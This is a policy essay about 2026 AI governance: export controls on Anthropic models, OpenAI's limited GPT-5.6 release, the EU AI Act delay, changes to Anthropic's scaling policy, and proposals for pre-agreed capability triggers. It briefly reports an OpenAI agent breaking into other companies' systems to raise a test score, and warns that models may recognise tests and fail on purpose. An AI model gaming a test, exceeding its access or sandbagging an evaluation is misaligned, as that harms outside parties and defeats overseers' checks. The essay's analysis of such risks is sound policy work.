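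Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether other models on the market had the same abilities (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted an answer by 26 June. On that day Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing progress in talks with the company and safeguards against what he called "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department ended the controls on 30 June, and when both models returned the next day, it had still not published an evaluation.

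Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The company had planned to release it to everyone. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI said it had shown officials what the model could do and they had asked for a limited start. By 8 July the administration had agreed to a full release, but a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

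No published document gives the government's reason for the request, but OpenAI's account suggests that officials reacted to the model's capabilities. OpenAI's reason for agreeing is easier to guess, since Anthropic had lost two products two weeks earlier. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said at the time that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

### A delay in Europe and a bill in Congress

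The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, *The National Law Review* reported that month.

When the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's duties in November 2025, it said, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. But more than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year pause that summer, and the Commission worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Risk forecasts played no visible part in the arguments for or against the delay, perhaps because the postponed duties mostly concern harms that already happen, such as discrimination.

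Lawmakers used the same amendment to ban apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced large numbers of such pictures around the start of 2026. This ban is the clearest example of an incident leading to a rule on AI, though none of the decisions in the table followed a disaster.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would ban AI that greatly surpasses human abilities and systems that show certain warning signs, and it would pause the development of advanced AI. Nobody has announced a superintelligent system, so the bill relies on forecasts more than anything in the table does. Congress has not passed it.

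The bill's fate so far is only weak evidence that forecasts fail to move governments. Congress passes very few of the bills introduced, and this bill's sponsors were not in the majority party. They also sought one of the most expensive measures proposed for AI, which the cost-loss rule justifies only at a far higher probability of harm than it requires for a 30-day preview. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to the magazine *Reason*.

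### Was any forecast decisive?

The best-known candidate is the scenario *AI 2027*. In May 2025 Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

Vance had received the warning and apparently understood it, but the administration kept its hands-off policy for another 11 months, until Mythos appeared. Nothing on record shows that *AI 2027* caused or hastened any of his decisions. It may have made him quicker to take Mythos seriously, but that is speculation. It could equally have strengthened his worry about China, since its plot centers on a race between the US and China.

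Few experiments have tested what moves lawmakers on AI. In a 2023 article in the *Policy Studies Journal*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff described emailing more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Emails with expert information and emails with a story drew about equal interest, and both drew more than a plain message about the organisation that sent it. The experiment measured whether legislators followed up on an email, not whether they would vote for a law, and it did not compare forecasts with demonstrations. Still, it suggests that legislators don't need a technical argument to pay attention to a technical subject.

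No forecast was clearly decisive. The 2023 extinction statement came closest. Sunak quoted it, but other influences had come before it. In the United States, a demonstration led the government to act within eight weeks, after years of warnings had not.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration shows what a model can do, but officials still have to judge what people will do with it. When Trump signed his order, the worry was that attackers would soon have a model like Mythos. Estimating how soon that would happen, how many attackers would have one and how much damage they would do is forecasting, even if nobody writes the estimates down.

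One forecast did come up in the White House dispute. Tech Policy Press quotes a speaker who predicted that others would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and concluded that the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone. Much of the June order follows that advice. The speaker used a short-range forecast of capabilities, the kind people can check soonest, to argue against restrictions.

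Demonstrations can also mislead. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unusually dangerous, and then testers get the model to find a flaw in some software. The table shows how much that should change her estimate, depending on how often an ordinary model would do the same.

| | An ordinary model would do it 90% of the time | An ordinary model would do it 5% of the time |
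|---|---|---|
| An unusually dangerous model would do it | 95% of the time | 95% of the time |
| Chance of unusual danger before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Chance after the test | 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.81) = 10.5% | 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) = 68% |

An official who sees an AI model find security flaws learns almost nothing if other public models can find the same ones, but she has good reason to worry if they can't. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers claimed to have found flaws that attackers could exploit, and Anthropic disputed how much that mattered. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, officials learned little from the evidence against Fable 5, which is why House members asked about other models. Without a published comparison, outsiders cannot tell who was right.

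People misread Covid projections when they missed the assumptions behind them. An AI demonstration comes with no stated assumptions, so it can seem to need no interpretation.

Forecasts made years earlier may also have influenced the 2026 decisions. Britain set up its testing institute in 2023, when most of the dangers it was to look for were still predictions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it early access to major new models. Arrangements like these allowed both governments to help test Fable 5 before its release. If the warnings of 2023 led to these arrangements, an official who acts on a test result is partly acting on those warnings.

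But the June export controls are a poor example of this. Reuters quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had approved Fable 5 for release after testing it. Officials then withdrew it because of a report from a company.

### China, lobbying and a short record

Rivalry with China could explain nearly all the American decisions, but it is little help in predicting them because it can lead to either more control or less. Trump put off his order because he feared losing the lead to China, and Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models to keep them from China. The rivalry does help to explain the kind of control the government chose. Trump's administration has restricted who may use certain models, but it has not limited how fast American companies may build them. Three days after the June order, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models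 widely available to their own staff.

Companies usually push for later or weaker rules, and the veto of SB 1047, the shorter preview period and the European delay all fit that pattern. But the strictest American measure began with a complaint from companies. Simple commercial rivalry does not explain the complaint, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as Congress sets out a fair process in law.

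All of these judgements rest on seven decisions, three of them made by one administration in less than four weeks. Those three are not independent, since the export controls probably made OpenAI more willing to agree to the limits on GPT-5.6. There is also much less evidence than there is for Covid. The wording of Lutnick's letter is public only because journalists obtained copies, and accounts of the arguments in the White House come largely from unnamed officials who took sides in them. Ministers' use of epidemic models in March 2020 looked different once an inquiry had published the minutes, and these decisions may also look different if their records are published.

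Counting decisions also leaves out the demonstrations that governments ignored. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies released them with extra safeguards, and the American government did not restrict them. A failure to prove a model safe is less striking than a successful break-in. Also, no government department was obviously responsible for the biological risk. Hacking threatens banks, which are the Treasury's business, and that may be why Bessent pressed for action and why Trump put the Treasury in charge of the new clearinghouse.

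## Would agreeing triggers in advance work for AI?

American officials spent two months arguing about how to respond to Claude Mythos Preview. A trigger agreed in advance could have settled part of that argument, as triggers based on hospital admissions did in Austin and those based on flood forecasts did in Bangladesh.

To build a trigger for AI, officials choose a dangerous capability that testers can observe, design a test for it and decide which result requires action. They also specify the action and the body that must carry it out. They do this before any model comes close to that result, while nobody knows which company the rule will affect first.

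### From a test result to an action

Suppose a government wants to know when AI models can attack well-defended organisations. Its testing institute builds a copy of a company's network, with up-to-date software and no planted weaknesses, and keeps the design secret. Developers must submit each new frontier model to the institute before release. The institute switches off the model's safeguards and gives it ten attempts without human help. If the model takes control of the network in at least three attempts, the following hypothetical timetable begins.

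| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testing institute | Tells the developer, the national cybersecurity agency and a named minister |
| 1 | Developer | Holds the release and limits use of the model inside the company |
| 14 | Cybersecurity agency | Has used the model to look for flaws in software that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on, and starts sending out fixes |
| 45 | Testing institute | Reports whether its staff could get round the developer's safeguards |
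| 60 | Minister | Publishes a decision to allow the release or extend the hold, with reasons. If she publishes nothing, the hold ends |

Setting a trigger still requires a forecast. Suppose the 60-day hold costs $500 million and would prevent half of a $20 billion loss from cyberattacks. Under the cost-loss rule, the hold is worthwhile only if the chance of those attacks is above 5%. Officials who set the trigger at three successes in ten are therefore judging that a model this capable raises the chance above 5%. They can make that judgement before companies start lobbying over a particular model, without predicting when it will arrive.

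President Trump's order of June 2026 contains only the first half of such a rule. It sets a test for which models count but doesn't require anyone to do anything about a model that meets it.

### Companies' if-then commitments

AI companies adopted triggers before governments did. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises to take stated safety measures if tests show that a model has a stated capability. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), METR policy director Painter describes these commitments as conditional red lines that help safety and security keep pace with AI.

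Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if, for example, a model could help someone make biological weapons. It grouped the safeguards into levels and left the higher ones largely undefined because it could not yet tell what much more capable models would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

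The policy did change what Anthropic built, according to Anthropic (2026). The company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and says it developed better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to comply. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and the frameworks helped inform laws such as California's SB 53. Anthropic reported these successes in the same announcement in which it explained why it was abandoning other parts of the policy.

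### RAND's looser triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to agree on "reassessment triggers", events that oblige officials to revisit their plans but don't commit them to a particular response. They suggest two such events: AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, plans based on slow progress would need revising.

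They warn against letting such indicators trigger an automatic response. They point out that AI had already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone had changed policy dramatically. They wrote this before Mythos, which changed American policy within eight weeks. Their other reason, that officials cannot fully anticipate the circumstances in which a model will cross a threshold, still holds.

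Officials can respond to a reassessment trigger by reassessing and then doing nothing. Austin's officials moved their own threshold as hospital admissions approached it, and a rule that only requires a discussion would be even easier to evade. A government could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for the discussion and publishing the outcome.

Sarma and colleagues also want different kinds of evidence to trigger different policies. Security measures should depend on what a model can do before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait until AI has visibly affected jobs. But governments need years to build up retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, so they have to start before they know whether they will need them.

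To decide what action a trigger should set off, officials need the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend, which estimate how an outcome changes with a policy. Suppose forecasters say there is a 30% chance that AI-assisted hackers will shut down a hospital network within two years. A health minister would have reason to worry, but she wouldn't know whether upgrading the hospitals' software would help. If the forecasters say 30% with the current software and 18% with upgrades, she can decide whether to upgrade. Upgrades costing $200 million would be worth buying if a shutdown would cost more than about $1.7 billion, which is $200 million divided by the 12-percentage-point reduction in risk.

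### Preparing without ranking the risks

Mengesha and colleagues think governments depend too much on predicting which disaster is most likely. Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread a virus, as happened with Covid. In the summer of 2026, the team instead proposed capability-based planning, which defence planners already use. A government lists actions, such as cutting off access to an AI model, that it might have to take in many different crises, and checks whether it could take them.

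The team began with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three questions with two possible answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team looked for scenarios to cover all eight combinations of answers, choosing the more severe when several fitted. Covering every combination makes it harder for planners to fill the library with whatever already worries them. Of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners used in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism.

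Raters then take each government capability and ask three yes-or-no questions, or gates, about each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also score, from one to three, how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do. A government could use these scores to choose capabilities without knowing how likely any scenario is. A cautious government could favour capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do severe harm, while another might fund only those that are essential in the worst scenarios.

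In the pilot, the team itself rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Under most of the decision rules they tried, the highest priorities were mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries. They put the gap between what a crisis would demand and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had most of them might still fail. The team calls these numbers illustrative, and rating everything would take thousands of judgements.

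Without likelihoods, every scenario counts equally, so a government may spend as much on a nearly impossible crisis as on a probable one, and whoever writes the library decides what matters. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't neutral. They also set no triggers, so a government cannot use their method to decide when to act. The government in the invented example could, however, use it to check whether its cybersecurity agency would be able to do its job by day 14.

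### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer promised to pause regardless of what other companies did. It said in its announcement that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described the security needed to keep the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

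Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models.

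Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Semafor quotes a board member who said the policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This is an odd objection to a commitment made in advance, because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not change his mind when he heard the Sirens.

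Anthropic gave good reasons for not promising the impossible, but it dropped the promise before anything had tested it. Anthropic says in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which rivals race ahead of a developer that has paused, "has not yet arisen". It kept the safeguards it could afford, including the filters it had already built, and gave up the promise that might have become extremely expensive. By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times, according to its list of versions. If a company can rewrite a trigger, it may comply only while doing so is inexpensive.

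### A pause without a trigger

Nine months later Anthropic did pause for a time. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment.

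No published threshold triggered this delay, and nobody outside the company could have required it. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated what these measures would achieve, a rare example of the conditional forecasts RAND asked for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. The table shows his estimates for the waiting periods, if companies keep to them throughout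 the period when AI is speeding up AI research.

| Policy | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result doesn't confirm that the forecasts are right. But the paper helps explain why the effects are small. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

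Lifland wants a much longer pause and so has reason to call this one inadequate, though he also calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible". His estimate covers only how long the pause would delay dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work by 100 more people could help with both even if dangerous capabilities were delayed by only three days. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit, so it is impossible to say whether the delay was worthwhile.

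OpenAI also paused training in 2026, after an AI agent trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the breach forced the pause, whereas the other company acted on its own judgement. After an earlier Anthropic slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

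### Has the model crossed the threshold?

People will dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold, partly because test results vary by chance. In the invented example, the trigger is three or more successful break-ins in ten attempts. A model that can break into the network 20% of the time would still set off the trigger in about 32% of tests, and a model that can do it half the time would set it off in about 95%. More attempts would reduce the effect of chance, but they can't show how dangerous a 20% success rate is.

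Anthropic ran into this problem when assessing the risk from biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too simple to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic's February policy sets another threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under that policy, Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR may have measured the earlier rate differently, and Anthropic has revised its policy since February, but this shows how easily two careful groups could disagree about whether a company has crossed such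 a threshold.

Disagreement about a threshold also makes it harder to cooperate. Suppose ten companies could prevent a disaster by giving up 100 units of revenue between them, and nine have given up 10 each. If everyone knows that exactly 100 is needed, the tenth company's share decides the outcome, so it should pay if the disaster would cost it more than 10. If the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, its share cuts the chance of disaster by only ten percentage points, so it should pay only if the disaster would cost it more than 100. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing enough when they were unsure where the danger threshold was.

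The best reply is to decide beforehand what to do when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed one, it added the safeguards anyway, which worked because they were affordable. But the company found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking governments and competitors to act, so caution in doubtful cases will probably be limited to affordable measures.

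### Can the test keep up with the models?

AI models quickly outgrow tests. Sarma and colleagues describe a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and the test could barely distinguish the best models. They recommend that independent bodies keep writing new tests and keep some secret. A trigger would then have to refer to a standard rather than a particular test, such as "a network as well defended as a typical bank's", and let the testers update the network.

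A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. A model cannot easily fake a break-in, so a success is strong evidence of ability, but it could fail on purpose. A government can therefore trust a trigger that goes off, but should not take a trigger that hasn't gone off as proof that a model is safe.

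### Will anyone act in time?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans that let companies continue until auditors find a model too dangerous to deploy. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only at the edge, with brakes that may work more slowly than the driver expects. Officials could set the threshold earlier, at a capability that usually comes before the dangerous one. But an early threshold produces more false alarms, and Mengesha notes that these damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. A waiting period for every new frontier model avoids this trade-off because it applies whatever the tests show.

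Governments also cause delay, and Anthropic cited their slowness as a reason for changing its policy. The American response to Mythos eases this concern somewhat, because it showed that officials can act within weeks when they are alarmed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, and argues that politicians will choose a flawed mechanism then unless someone designs the mechanisms now. That is a good reason to prepare triggers even if no government is ready to adopt them.

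The objection about competitors is harder to answer. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that paused alone for a year could lose its lead without making anyone safer. Anthropic's current policy includes commitments that apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Such promises are easy to make, but they work only if each company can check on the others. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has said a pause would need the leading labs to join and to prove that they had slowed down.

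A national law could bind every company in one country. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. The two views are compatible for a short hold, like the 60-day delay in the invented example, but they conflict over a pause that lasts until somebody has proved a model safe.

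### Who would enforce it?

A company's if-then commitment gives outsiders no power over the company, just as Austin's highest alert gave the city no power to close a restaurant. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file their triggers and planned responses. A company could post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Companies have a reason to resist, since vague promises leave them more freedom. Someone would also have to judge whether the trigger had been met.

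Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release of a model and its use inside a company, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees but expects the decisions to be contested because the science of assessing AI risk is weak.

The American government already has some of this power, but when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, officials published no test result, no standard for the models to meet and no date for a decision. An agreed trigger would supply all three. It would also stop officials from holding back a model that had met the standard merely because they distrusted its developer. Officials may be as reluctant as Anthropic to give up the freedom to decide case by case.
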